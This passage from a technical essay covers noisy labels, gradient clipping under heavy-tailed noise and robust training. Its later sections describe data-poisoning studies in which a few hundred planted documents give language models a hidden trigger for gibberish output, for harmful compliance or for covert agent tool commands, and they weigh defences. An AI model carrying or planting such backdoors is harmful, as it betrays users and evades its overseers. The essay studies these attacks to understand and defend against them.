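They then replaced 30% of the labels with random wrong ones. Removing low-scoring examples first now made accuracy collapse, because the mislabelled examples tended to have the highest scores and so were removed last. If none of them had been removed, discarding 40% of the data would have left a training set with half its labels wrong. Removing high-scoring examples first initially improved accuracy. On the digits and photographs, doing this with the early-error score worked almost as well as a ranking that used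 the true labels to remove the errors first.

The same score can therefore support opposite decisions depending on how many labels are wrong, and the analyst has to find out that number in some other way. Errors are also easier to spot in the experiment than they often are in practice, because random wrong labels are unrelated to the image, whereas human annotators make most of their mistakes on hard examples. Freese and Theunissen acknowledge that their artificial noise may make the results look too optimistic, and they did not test larger datasets.

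### Mislabel detectors and minority classes

A mislabel detector gives each example a trust score, usually based on a trained model's confidence in the recorded label. These scores tend to be too low for small classes, because models are often underconfident about them. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (Chibane, George and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with text messages, 90% of which are legitimate and the rest spam. The five messages with the lowest trust scores from an ordinary detector were all labeled "spam", and three of them really were spam, so deleting all five would have removed good examples of the rare class.

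The proposed remedy is calibration, which adjusts a model's confidence to match how often it is right, so that predictions made with 70% confidence are correct about 70% of the time. After calibration, the five messages that the detector rated least trustworthy included two spam messages mislabeled as "legitimate".

One study tested four detectors of wrong labels on 19 text and tabular datasets labeled by rules of thumb, with between 3% and 50% of the labels wrong. The uncalibrated detectors removed examples from minority classes at a higher rate than examples in general. Calibration made the two rates about equal and significantly improved the final classifiers for all four detectors.

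A few dozen correctly labelled calibration examples were enough to improve the results, and the benefit levelled off after a few hundred. When the calibration labels contained the same kinds of error as the training labels, calibration did not improve the results on average. The researchers also used a clean validation set to decide how much data to remove, so even the uncalibrated detectors benefited from labels known to be correct.

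Equal removal rates are not always the right goal, because rare classes may contain more errors. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Classifying Long-tailed and Label-noise Data via Disentangling and Unlearning* that annotators mistake rare things for common ones more often than the reverse. Their example is pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, which doctors reading X-rays may misdiagnose as the more common pneumonia. Such mistakes shrink the rare class further and leave some of its members labelled as the common one.

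The researchers simulated errors of this kind in CIFAR-10, in which the largest class was initially ten times the size of the smallest. They compared ordinary training with co-teaching, which trains two networks that each select examples with small prediction errors for the other to learn from. With 10% noise, co-teaching reached 83% accuracy and ordinary training 75%. With 40% noise, the ratio between the largest and smallest classes rose to 25, and co-teaching reached only 30% accuracy, compared with 59% for ordinary training. Ignoring suspicious examples can therefore do more harm than the errors themselves when rare examples and wrong labels overlap. An X-ray of a collapsed lung labeled "pneumonia" is still informative once someone corrects the label, which is a reason to recheck suspicious examples instead of deleting them.

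### Rare products and defective ones

Factory inspection presents the same problem without labels. An anomaly detector learns from photographs what normal products look like, then flags anything different. *TailedCore* (Jung, Park and colleagues, 2025) studies training sets in which some products appear in very few photographs and some photographs of common products show defects. The uncommon products and the defects are both rare patterns in the training data, and the paper calls this a "tail-versus-noise dilemma".

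Three of the seven detectors in the comparison, including the paper's own, store small patches of the training photographs and measure how far each patch of a new photograph is from the nearest stored one. PatchCore keeps patches that differ as much as possible from one another, so it retains defects as well as rare products. SoftPatch first deletes the 15% of patches that look most like outliers, which removes most patches from rare products along with the defects.

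The table shows results on a collection of 15 types of object and surface, nine of them rare. Defective photographs made up 10% of the training set. Each figure is the percentage of times a randomly chosen defective item scores as more anomalous than a normal one, so guessing would give 50.

| Detector | Rare products, four photographs each | Common products | Rare products, one photograph each | Common products |
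|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 92.2 | 71.2 | 86.4 | 70.5 |
| SoftPatch | 67.7 | 97.5 | 60.7 | 97.5 |
| TailedCore | 95.8 | 95.3 | 93.5 | 95.8 |

TailedCore, the researchers' own method, largely avoids the trade-off by using both the patches of each photograph and a numerical summary of the whole image. A scratch changes a few patches but has little effect on the summary, whereas a different product changes both. The method uses the summaries to estimate how many training photographs show the same product. It then cleans the patches as SoftPatch does and adds back those from products that appear to be rare. In tests on two collections, it missed 0.1% of the rare photographs and wrongly included 5% of the defective ones.

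This works because defects are small and the image summaries distinguish products well. Jung and colleagues found that less discriminating summaries gave worse results, and that their method still misclassified some defective items as rare products. They also assumed that every photograph of a rare product shows a normal item. If the only photograph of a product shows a cracked item, TailedCore will store the crack as normal, and no other photograph in the training set can correct the error.

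### Knowledge from outside the sample

In all these cases, the analyst can separate errors from rare good observations only by knowing how the errors arise. It helps most to know which fields can be wrong, whether errors are equally common among rare and ordinary cases, and how errors compare with real variation. Assumptions about any of these can be wrong, and the analyst may not be able to tell from the sample.

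Checking a few records against an independent source is often more reliable. Suppose the insurer has 10,000 claims, 100 of them for 20,000 and the rest averaging 100, and it phones the customers behind 20 of the large claims, chosen at random. If all 20 confirm the amount, the insurer can be 95% confident that no more than about 14% of the large claims are errors, since a higher share would probably have produced at least one error among the 20. If each erroneous claim should have been for 100, the true average claim is then between 271 and 299. Without the calls, it could be between 100 and 299.

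## Capping influence while a model is being trained

People training a neural network can't check every text or photograph in the training set with its source, but they can limit how much any one of them changes the network. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) draws a small batch of examples and computes a gradient for each one, which is the vector of rates at which the network's error on that example changes with each parameter. It then moves the parameters a short step against the average gradient and repeats with a new batch.

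Ideally, each step would use the mean gradient over all the data the model is meant to learn from. The batch average estimates that mean. Each example's gradient therefore serves as an observation, and one enormous gradient can ruin a step just as one mistyped claim can ruin a sample mean.

### Clipping the batch or each example

Suppose a model has one parameter, and a batch of 64 examples gives 63 gradients of +1 and one of −1,000. Their average is −14.6. Most training code clips the length of this average. With a cap of 1, the result is −1, and the parameter moves the wrong way. Clipping each example's gradient at 1 before averaging gives (63 − 1)/64, or about 0.97, close to the average of 1 for the good examples alone.

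Batch clipping was invented to limit the length of a step. This prevents a single catastrophic step, but one bad example can still determine the step's direction. Nekrasova, Sidorov and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-L^α Noise, Strong Guarantees*, trace the method to work on recurrent neural networks, whose gradients can suddenly explode, and note its use in training large language models such as GPT-3 and LLaMA.

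Per-example clipping came from differential privacy, which guarantees that a trained model would probably have turned out much the same without any one person's record. Martín Abadi and colleagues applied differential privacy to neural networks in 2016. With a cap of 1 on the size of each example's gradient, removing one example changes the sum of the gradients by at most 1, and the algorithm adds enough random noise to hide a change of that size. Clipping is meant to limit the influence of genuine examples, especially those from unusual people, who are easier to recognise, even though this can make the model less accurate.

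In *Robust and Fast Training via Per-Sample Clipping*, Nobile and Grohs (2026) point out that per-sample clipping had been used only for privacy because handling gradients one at a time takes so many computing resources. They propose using it to deal with heavy-tailed gradients.

### Caps that rise with the batch

Nobile and Grohs assume that every gradient is genuine but that the variance may be infinite. For some p above 1 and at most 2, the average of the gradient's length raised to the power p is no more than σ^p. In a batch of n examples, they clip the k-th gradient at a length of

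σk^(1/p)

and average the results. With σ = 1 and p = 2, the cap is 1 for the first example and 8 for the sixty-fourth. The order of the examples is arbitrary, so what matters is that the typical cap grows with the batch. A cap of order σn^(1/p) balances the bias from clipping against the random error from the large gradients that remain. Both are then of order σn^(−(p−1)/p), and both vanish as the batch grows.

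Their first theorem concerns the true gradient, which is short where no small change to the parameters would help much. Let Δ be the gap between the model's starting error and the lowest possible error, and let training take T steps of a small enough size η. The expected squared length of the true gradient, averaged over the steps, is at most

2Δ/(ηT) + 8σ²n^(−2(p−1)/p).

Longer training reduces the first term and larger batches reduce the second. For a batch of 64, the second term is 0.125σ² when p = 2 and 0.5σ² when p = 1.5. When p = 1.2 it is 2σ², which is uninformative because the moment assumption already keeps the squared length below σ².

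The second theorem covers a single run with probability 1 − δ. It divides the caps by (log(1/δ) + 1/4)^(1/p), and the second term becomes

49σ²((log(1/δ) + log T + 1/4)/n)^(2(p−1)/p).

For 10,000 steps and δ = 1%, this falls below σ² only if the batch has more than about 690 examples when p = 2, or 4,800 when p = 1.5. The theorem is more useful for its rate, which implies that halving the gradient's length eventually takes 16 times as many examples when p = 2, 32 times when p = 1.5 and 256 times when p = 1.2. According to an earlier lower bound, no method that relies on noisy gradients can improve on this rate by more than constant and logarithmic factors.

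A fixed cap can leave a permanent error even when every example is genuine. Suppose 99% of examples have a gradient of −1 and 1% have a gradient of 199, so the true mean is +1. Clipping each gradient at 10 changes the mean to −0.89, so training moves the model in the wrong direction, however long it lasts. Clipping the batch average at 10 would do little harm, because fewer than one in 200 batches of 64 examples would reach the cap. Per-example clipping protects better against a single wrong gradient, but it can also suppress rare informative ones.

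Nekrasova and colleagues prove that this error is unavoidable with a fixed cap. They study convex problems, where the error surface is a single valley, and use one example per step. If R is the distance from the starting point to the best parameters and the cap τ is large enough, the remaining error is of order Rσ^p/τ^(p−1). Doubling the cap halves this error when p = 2 but divides it by only about 1.4 when p = 1.5. They also construct a valley whose sides are less steep than the bias from clipping. There, the average clipped gradient always pushes the parameters away from the bottom, so no choice of step sizes removes the error. Raising the cap in proportion to K^(1/p) for a run of K steps does remove it.

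Liu (2025), in *Clipped Gradient Methods for Nonsmooth Convex Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noise*, also sets a higher cap for longer runs, and proves a tighter bound when the noise is spread over many directions. For p = 1.5 and an effective dimension of 1,000, this refinement makes the bound's leading term at least ten times smaller.

### Tests on noise, images and text

Nobile and Grohs compared per-example clipping with batch clipping and with normalised SGD, which gives every step the same length. In their first test, they minimised a quadratic function of ten parameters under Pareto noise, whose tails are heavier when the tail index is lower. They ran each method for 2,000 steps with batches of 64 and untuned settings. The table gives the average gradient length during training.

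| Tail index | Batch clipping | Normalised SGD | Per-example clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0.416 | 0.416 | 0.227 |
| 1.5 | 0.566 | 0.566 | 0.267 |
| 1.2 | 1.071 | 1.071 | 0.329 |

These settings favoured per-example clipping, which could take longer steps because its caps rose from 1 to 64 within each batch while the batch cap stayed at 1. At an index of 1.5, the smallest gradient norm was about 0.094 for all three methods. But per-example clipping also did best after the researchers tuned each method separately.

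The second test used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, trained on 45,000 small photographs in 100 classes from CIFAR-100. Test accuracy was 58.0% for plain SGD, 58.8% with batch clipping and 64.6% with per-example clipping. Per-example clipping took 162 minutes, compared with 119 for plain SGD, but its validation accuracy was already more than five points higher after 119 minutes.

Batch clipping had almost no effect because only 0.13% of batch averages exceeded its cap. Per-example clipping shortened about 11 of the 64 gradients in each batch. Nobile and Grohs suggest that a few outliers with very large gradients explain the gain, though about a sixth of the gradients were clipped. They do not report whether the clipped photographs were mislabelled, rare or just hard to classify. Accuracy on the training set rose from 81% to 89%, so clipping did not stop the model from fitting more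 of its examples.

This test supports limiting each example's influence, but it doesn't support the rising caps in the theorems. After 40 passes through the data, a constant cap gave 60.2% validation accuracy, while the best rising cap gave 59.4%.

The third test used the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Per-example clipping was too slow to be worthwhile, so Nobile and Grohs clipped small groups of examples. Each step processed 64 groups of eight text sequences one after another, because the hardware could not hold them all at once. The usual advice is to add up the groups' gradients and clip once at the end. They instead clipped each group's gradient at 1 before adding it, so a bad sequence could spoil only its own group's contribution to the step.

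After 5,000 steps, this lowered the validation loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts unseen text, at all three learning rates tested. The loss fell from 3.350 to 3.341 at the lowest rate and from 3.292 to 3.283 at the highest. These reductions were much smaller than the 0.057 difference in loss between the lowest and highest learning rates with ordinary clipping. The method took about 1% more time.

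### Normalised steps, signs and plain SGD

Normalised SGD divides the batch average by its own length, so it needs neither a cap nor an estimate of σ. Nobile and Grohs credit Hübler and colleagues with proving in 2024 that it uses the fewest examples possible, up to constants, under heavy-tailed noise. But its best step size depends on the starting gap Δ, which is usually unknown. Its guarantee also covers only the average length of the gradient, not its average squared length. On the batch with one gradient of −1,000, it would take a full step the wrong way. The guarantee still holds despite such mistakes because genuine noise rarely reverses the average of a large batch.

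Sign-based optimisers limit the step for each parameter separately. SignSGD keeps only the sign of each coordinate of the averaged gradient, so every parameter moves the same distance. Lion does the same with two running averages of past gradients, and Muon applies a matrix version of the sign to whole tables of parameters. *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (Yu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) proves that all three converge under noise with infinite variance, even if the noise grows with the gradient. After T steps, the average length of the gradient is of order T^(−(p−1)/(3p−2)), so halving it takes 16, 32 or 256 times as many steps when p is 2, 1.5 or 1.2.

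Yu and colleagues suggest that this explains why Lion and Muon often train language models faster than AdamW, the standard optimiser. Gradients in language modelling are heavy-tailed because a few words are very common and most are rare. The advantage shrinks in image tasks, where the noise is usually more concentrated. Theoretical guarantees for AdamW's relatives are weaker. Yu and colleagues cite a proof that Adam and AdaGrad can converge poorly under heavy-tailed noise, and that clipping fixes this. Zhu and Huang (2026), in *High-probability convergence of adaptive, proximal, and clipped Adam-type methods*, prove a guarantee for Adam that requires noise with tails no heavier than Gaussian. Their guarantee for a clipped version still requires a condition slightly stronger than finite variance.

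Sign-based methods average the gradients before taking signs, so a single example can still determine the result. Many also use momentum, a running average of recent gradients. If the momentum keeps 90% of its previous value at each step, one batch like the one above would move the parameter in the wrong direction for five steps.

Yu and colleagues report that Fatkhullin and colleagues in 2025 and Liu in 2026 independently proved that plain SGD, without clipping, can converge at the best possible rate under heavy tails. Those proofs require the whole gradient to have a finite p-th moment, whereas Yu and colleagues require this only of the noise.

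The difference matters even in a model with one parameter x. If the error is x²/2 and the gradient noise has infinite variance, a single plain gradient step makes the expected error infinite, because the error depends on the square of the noise. If the error is |x|, the expected error stays finite. The stronger assumption rules out the first case, because the true gradient there grows without limit as x moves away from zero.

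*High-Probability Guarantees for SGD under β-Heavy-Tailed Gradient Noise* (2026) compares SGD with and without clipping under one model of heavy-tailed noise, and finds that both bounds depend on the tails in the same way. Clipping removes the need for one assumption and for a restriction on the step size. The cap is so high that the noise has at most a δ/4 chance of ever exceeding it during the run.

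### A fixed share of bad examples

Nobile and Grohs, Nekrasova and colleagues, Liu, and Zhu and Huang prove theorems about clipping, and Yu and colleagues develop a theory of sign-based methods. All of these results assume that each gradient, before clipping, equals the true gradient on average. An adversary who replaces examples can violate that assumption, so the results do not cover adversaries.

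Rising caps then become a weakness. Suppose 1% of the examples in each batch are bad, with gradients that all point the same way and reach their caps. With σ = 1 and p = 2, Nobile and Grohs's caps average about 67 in a batch of 10,000, so the bad examples shift the estimated gradient by 0.67. The theorem bounds the typical error from genuine noise by 0.03. In a batch of a million, that bound falls to 0.003, but the shift rises to 6.7.

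*Last-Iterate Convergence of Clipped SGD with Linear Decay* (2026) does include an adversary, who may inspect each gradient as it arrives and replace up to q of the T gradients in a run. The method clips at

τ = σ(T/(log(8/δ) + q))^(1/p),

unless the smoothness of the problem requires a higher cap. For a million steps with p = 2 and δ = 1%, the cap is about 387σ if there are no bad gradients and 10σ if there are 10,000. The lower value is the same cap of σ/√ε that balanced the two losses for a mean with ε = 1%.

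The error bound contains a term of order σR((log(8/δ) + q)/T)^((p−1)/p), where R is again an upper bound on the distance from the starting parameters to the best ones. If q stays fixed, this term shrinks to zero as training continues. If q is a fixed share ε of T, an error of order σRε^((p−1)/p) remains. In both formulas, log(8/δ) has the same effect as additional bad gradients, much as it did in the comparison of rates for means.

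The cap in that theorem requires an upper limit on q. Merad and Gaïffas (2023), in *Robust Stochastic Optimization via Gradient Quantile Clipping*, instead set the cap at a quantile of recent gradient lengths, which a few very large gradients cannot raise much. Their guarantees cover convex and non-convex problems, and allow infinite variance and a share of outliers in the data stream.

### A robust mean at every step

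If many bad gradients have ordinary length and point the same way, clipping by length cannot detect them. *Robust Estimation via Robust Gradient Estimation* (Prasad, Suggala and colleagues, 2018) therefore replaces the average gradient with a robust estimate of the mean gradient. For contaminated data, it uses Lai, Rao and Vempala's estimator, which looks for the directions in which outliers could have shifted the mean. For heavy tails, it uses the geometric median of block means. *On the Benefits of Accelerated Optimization in Robust and Private Estimation* (2025) uses the same estimator for contaminated data in accelerated versions of gradient descent.

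Prasad and colleagues tested the first version on linear regression with 10% of the records replaced by bad ones that had widely spread inputs and responses of zero. Its error stayed near 0.1 as the number of inputs grew, while the errors of least squares, Huber's estimator and the other methods increased. They also used it to reconstruct photographs of faces partly covered by random blocks. Its average error was 0.09, compared with 0.21 for least squares and 0.05 for the best possible reconstruction. With too much contamination, the method never moved from its starting point.

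Gao, Lowy and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Rates for Robust Stochastic Convex Optimization*, give a version with a nearly optimal guarantee under strong contamination. They assume that the average error over the clean data is a smooth, convex function of the parameters, and that the gradients have a standard deviation of at most σ in every direction. The parameters must stay within a region of diameter D. Training works as follows:

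1. Round the current parameters to the nearest point on a fine grid.
2. Compute every example's gradient at that point.
3. Run the weight-lowering version of the filter on these gradients until it has removed about 2ε of the total weight.
4. Move the parameters a step against the weighted mean of the gradients, and bring them back into the region if they leave it.
5. After the last step, report the average of all the parameter values along the way.

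The grid is needed because the gradients change with the parameters. The filter works only if the good gradients form a stable set, and proving this for infinitely many parameter values at once would require stronger assumptions about individual examples. With a finite grid, it has to be proved only at the grid points. The grid is fine enough that rounding to it changes the true gradient by at most σ√ε, which is no larger in order than the error corruption already causes. The computer doesn't have to store the grid, since it can find the nearest point by rounding each parameter.

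With probability at least 1 − δ, the final error exceeds the lowest possible error by at most order

σD√ε + σD√(d log(1/δ)/n),

ignoring further logarithms, where d is now the number of parameters and n the size of the whole dataset. The first term comes from misjudging the slope by about σ√ε over a distance of up to D. More data reduces only the second term. Gao and colleagues also construct problems on which any algorithm has an error of order σD√ε + σD√(d/n) at least half the time. With σ and D both equal to 1 and 1% of the data corrupted, an error of order 0.1 therefore remains however many examples the analyst collects.

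The corruption error reaches that order once n is about d/ε, or 100,000 examples for 1,000 parameters. An earlier method, SEVER, trains a model, filters the examples by their gradients and trains again. Its guarantee requires one set of good examples that is stable at every parameter value. Meeting this requirement takes on the order of 20 million examples if individual gradients can deviate from the mean by up to 10σ, and the guarantee does not apply if the deviations have no limit. Gao and colleagues arrived at this requirement after correcting a mistake in SEVER's original proof.

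In *Asymptotic Normality of Robust Risk Minimizers*, Minsker makes the estimate of the model's error robust instead of its gradient. The analyst then has to protect only one number when comparing two candidate models. On large, clean samples, the resulting parameters are as precise as those from ordinary training. With outliers, the guaranteed convergence rate is slower, and the optimisation problem usually stops being convex, which makes it harder to solve.

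Gao and colleagues' theorem does not cover neural networks, because their error surfaces are not convex. The required sample size would also be a problem. With 124 million parameters and ε = 1%, d/ε is 12.4 billion examples, and the algorithm would need a gradient from each one at every step.

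## Whether the share of bad data is the right measure of the threat

Gao and colleagues' bound for robust training, like nearly all guarantees for contaminated data, depends on the contamination rate ε. By this measure, an attacker who can plant only a fixed number of documents becomes less dangerous as training sets grow. With a hundred times as much clean data, ε falls by a factor of about 100 and the bound's √ε term by a factor of about 10. In experiments on language models, however, some attacks did not weaken in this way when clean data was added.

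### 250 documents at four model sizes

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted documents in the training data of 72 language models. The documents trained a model to write gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared in its input. Security researchers call this a backdoor because the model behaves normally until someone uses the phrase.

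The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Half of them learned from about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, or 12 billion tokens for the smallest size and 260 billion for the largest. The other half had either 600 million or 2 billion parameters and learned from half or twice as much text per parameter. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 bad documents at random through each training set and ran every combination three times.

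They measured success by comparing the perplexity of a model's output, or how unpredictable the text is, with and without the phrase. An increase of more than 50 meant visibly damaged text. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250. Anthropic's published figures show that 250 documents raised perplexity by about 240 in the smallest model and by at least 400 in the other three. Those documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's, so a 22-fold reduction in ε, the share of bad data, gave no protection.

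Smaller experiments gave the same pattern. In one, the planted text taught a model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German. The researchers varied its share from 0.1% to 5%, and success still depended mainly on how many planted examples the model had seen. Planted examples were less effective when many fell in the same batch, perhaps because the model then took fewer training steps on them. In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a chat model to comply with harmful requests only after a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed how many planted examples the attack needed.

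The number of bad examples needed varies with the task. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion parameters, testing a backdoor meant to make an AI agent issue hidden commands to its software tools. No run with fewer than 750 bad examples succeeded, even when they made up 49% of the data, and success became common at about 1,000. Here too, the count rather than the share predicted success. But the clean data varied only fourfold, from 795 to 3,181 examples, so this is a much weaker test of whether the required count stays constant.

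Souly and colleagues did not demonstrate a complete attack. They studied only a few simple behaviours and did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. Anthropic adds that earlier work found it harder to plant behaviours such as bypassing safety guardrails, and that nobody yet knows whether the pattern holds for larger models. An attacker would also have to get the 250 documents into the training set, which may be harder than writing them.

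### A small average error with total failure on rare inputs

These results are consistent with the theorems, which bound an error averaged over the clean data. An average error of 0.1% can still mean failing every time on one input in a thousand, and an attacker can choose inputs much rarer than that.

In *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023) bound the error separately for clean inputs and inputs that carry the trigger. In their model, each training example has probability ε of receiving the trigger and the attacker's label. They prove that the attack's effect depends on the trigger and the distribution of clean data as well as on ε. A trigger of a given size does the most harm when it moves inputs in the direction where clean data thin out fastest.

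Their definitions explain why. Let g(x) be the density of clean examples at an input x and b(x) the density of bad ones. Among the training examples at x, the bad share is

εb(x) / ((1 − ε)g(x) + εb(x)).

When g(x) is close to zero, this is close to one, however small ε is.

Suppose that 250 bad documents in a corpus of 100 million contain a phrase that also appears in ten genuine ones. The overall bad share, ε, is 0.00025%, but 96% of the documents with the phrase are bad. Doubling the genuine text halves ε but adds only ten genuine documents with the phrase, so 93% of the documents with the phrase are still bad. If the phrase appeared in 1% of genuine documents in the original corpus, only 0.025% of the documents with it would be bad. A model that fails every time the rare phrase appears has almost the same average error on ordinary text as one that never fails on it, because only one ordinary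 document in ten million contains the phrase.

A calculation in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) shows that a small change to a classifier can have a large effect on inputs containing a trigger. The classifier scores inputs by a weighted sum, and the trigger moves them a distance α in a direction the classifier initially ignores. Adding a weight of 1/√α in that direction raises the score of every triggered input by √α. With α = 100, the new weight is 0.1 and triggered scores rise by 10, while an ordinary input's score changes by only 0.1 times its position along that direction. As α grows, the added weight shrinks towards zero while its effect on triggered inputs keeps growing.

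This mechanism may explain the results for language models, but that is an inference, because Souly and colleagues' main experiment did not vary how common the phrase was. The mechanism also doesn't explain why 100 planted documents were too few, since they would already make up nearly all the documents containing a rare phrase. The model evidently needs a minimum number of examples to learn the behaviour.

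The way training works suggests why the number of bad documents needed to plant a backdoor need not grow with the corpus. How far each bad document moves the parameters depends on the learning rate and the batch, not directly on the size of the corpus. Clean documents reverse that movement only to the extent that they affect the same behaviour. If almost none of them contain the trigger phrase, further training on them does little to correct it. This is an inference, though it fits the finding that the backdoor weakens slowly under further clean training.

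### Learning from a few good documents and from a few bad ones

A model that memorises rare examples can learn a fact from a handful of documents, and the training algorithm applies the same update whether or not the fact is true. This suggests that the ability to learn from a few good examples also allows a few bad ones to mislead the model. Souly and colleagues note that larger models generally need fewer examples to learn something, which may offset the diluting effect of their larger training sets.

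*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) gives theoretical support for this view. It compares a linear classifier with one that also has a squared term, which can align itself with the trigger. In both, the attack changes accuracy on clean inputs by only order ε². As the share of bad data ε falls, the trigger must grow in proportion to ε^(−1/2) for the linear classifier to keep the attack equally successful, but only ε^(−1/4) for the other. If ε falls 22-fold, the trigger must be 4.7 times as strong for the linear classifier and 2.2 times for the other. Learning new features thus lets a weaker trigger succeed. But the required strength still depends on the share, so the theory does not show that a constant number of bad examples is enough when the trigger stays the same, and Souly and colleagues used the same trigger phrase at every size.

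The *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if the most efficient learner needs n clean examples to predict a particular input correctly, no defence can tolerate more than about N/n bad examples in a training set of N. The intuition is that with more bad examples than that, a random sample of n would usually include at least one. A learner that needs fewer clean examples could therefore tolerate more bad ones.

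Which view applies seems to depend on whether the rest of the data shows the correct response. Suppose a true fact appears in one document in ten million. Any learner needs at least ten million documents to have a fair chance of seeing it, so in a corpus of 100 million, about ten false documents would reach the conjecture's limit. Here it is hard to learn rare facts while resisting false ones, because nothing else in the corpus contradicts the false version. If a backdoor instead uses a meaningless phrase as its trigger, the right response is to ignore the phrase and continue the text normally, which a model can learn from ordinary documents. The conjecture's limit then rises in proportion to the corpus, so it leaves room for a defence that resists the backdoor and still learns rare facts, though ordinary training evidently does not provide one.

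### Defences against a fixed number of documents

The filter would probably miss such a small group, because a share ε of the data at a distance D from the rest adds only about εD² to the variance. With ε at 0.00016%, the planted documents would have to lie about 790 standard deviations away to double the variance in any direction. If they lie closer, the filter stops and correctly certifies that they have not moved the mean far, but the backdoor remains.

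Removing the most suspicious 1% of the text would discard about 6,000 times as much as the attacker planted, and the rarest genuine documents would be among the most likely to be lost. A detector that recognises planted text more specifically can still help, even if it misses some. If an attack needs about 250 surviving documents, a detector that catches 90% of planted documents raises the number the attacker must plant to about 2,500, and one that catches 99% raises it to about 25,000.

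Capping each document's gradient guards against one document having an enormous effect, but the 250 documents act together, and their gradients need not be unusually large. A lower cap might weaken each of them and raise the number the attacker needs, but it would equally weaken a genuine document about something rare. Adding ordinary clean data does not help much either, and according to *SilentCall* it keeps the backdoor hidden until someone uses the trigger.

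Anthropic argues that defenders nevertheless have some advantage, because the attacker must choose the documents first. Defenders can then inspect the data and the trained model, and adapt their methods to the attacks they find.

### The loss of quality on ordinary text

In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) measured how bad training data affects a language model's performance on clean text alone, which is closer to what contamination theory bounds. They trained models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text mixed with documents in which a trigger preceded either gibberish or an unexpected switch to French. They used larger shares of bad text than research on backdoors does. They compared each model with one of the same size that had trained on clean data for equally long.

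The relative increase in perplexity, Δ, approximately followed a power law:

Δ ≈ Cε^a.

The exponent a was generally not a whole number. Both a and C drifted during training, and at the planned end of training both were higher for larger models. A higher exponent means quality recovers faster as the share of bad data falls.

Halder and colleagues prove that a smooth problem would normally give an exponent of exactly 2. In a one-parameter example, the clean error is θ²/2, which is lowest at θ = 0, and the error on bad data is (θ − 1)²/2. Training on a mixture with a share ε of bad data settles at θ = ε, where the clean error is ε²/2, so halving ε divides the damage by four. In the general proof, the best parameters also move by an amount proportional to ε. The clean error is flat at its minimum, so the damage is proportional to the square of that movement. The theorem requires error functions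 that a Taylor series describes exactly near the clean optimum, and a minimum that curves upwards in every direction.

A non-integer exponent must therefore come from something less regular. Heavy tails can produce one if the cap changes with ε. If clean values exceed u with probability u^(−q), the best cap for a mean leaves an error of order ε^(1−1/q), as derived earlier. The loss of quality depends on the square of that error, so it is of order ε^(2−2/q).

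### How thinly the clean data are spread

Halder and colleagues built an exactly solvable regression model with P parameters and D examples, where each example carries information about one parameter chosen at random. Clean examples are heavy-tailed with exponent q, and their responses contain no noise. Bad examples have ordinary inputs, but their responses are wrong by an amount proportional to the cap, which keeps them just below it. The result depends on φ = P/D, the number of parameters per example.

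If every parameter has abundant data, each one receives the same small share ε of bad examples. With a cap at τ, the excess error is then of order (τ^(1−q) + ετ)², where the first term is the part of the clean tail that the cap removes and the second is the shift from bad data. The best cap is of order ε^(−1/q), which gives an excess error of order ε^(2−2/q), the same exponent as before.

If φ stays fixed while ε shrinks, most parameters eventually receive no bad examples. About a share ε/φ of them receive a bad example, with too few clean ones to outweigh it. Each of those estimates is off by an amount of order τ, which adds an amount of order ετ² to the average squared error. Capping also introduces error in the parameters that received a clean value beyond the cap, a share of order τ^(−q). The cap that minimizes the sum τ^(−q) + ετ² is of order ε^(−1/(q+2)), and the excess error is then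 of order ε^(q/(q+2)).

The table shows how much the excess error falls, ignoring constants, when the share of bad data falls by a factor of 100. In a smooth problem, the excess error would fall by a factor of 10,000.

| Tail exponent q | Exponent, φ fixed | Fall in error | Exponent, abundant data | Fall in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.43 | 7 times | 0.67 | 22 times |
| 2 | 0.50 | 10 times | 1.00 | 100 times |
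| 4 | 0.67 | 22 times | 1.50 | 1,000 times |

Both exponents are proved for this simplified model, and simulations agreed with them for q between 1.5 and 4. At q = 2, the fitted exponent moved from 1.0 to 0.5 as φ increased. When q is below about 1.24, abundant data give the lower exponent.

The case with fixed φ resembles a backdoor in that bad data reach only a few places but dominate there. But here the damage is large enough to show in the average, because the errors grow with the cap and an ordinary test covers every parameter equally.

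The link to real language models is a hypothesis. Training makes fast progress along directions in which the error curves steeply and very little along flat ones. Halder and colleagues argue that limited training time therefore acts as a cap on the inverse of the curvature. If that inverse is heavy-tailed, a similar balance produces a power law. Measurements on one model with 168 million parameters supported the heavy tail. The argument also assumes that training stops near the point where the clean and bad effects balance, and the researchers describe it as a plausible mechanism with several untested assumptions. They warn that the observed law may not extend to very small ε, so it would be unsafe to extrapolate it to the 0.00016% of the backdoor experiment.

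The theory implies that knowing ε is not enough to choose the best cap. With q = 2 and ε = 0.01%, the best cap is of order 100 when every parameter has abundant data and of order 10 when φ is fixed. Using a cap of order 100 when φ is fixed raises the excess error from order 0.01 to order 1. Using a cap of order 10 when every parameter has abundant data raises it from order 0.0001 to order 0.01. The language models in the study were also trained with batch clipping and still lost quality as ε grew.

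Deleting data has a similar limit. The bad examples in the solvable model have ordinary inputs and stay below the cap, so a rule that deletes extreme values would miss them. Comparing examples that concern the same parameter could expose one bad response among a hundred good ones. But if a parameter has only one good example and one bad one, comparing them shows that they disagree but not which one to delete.
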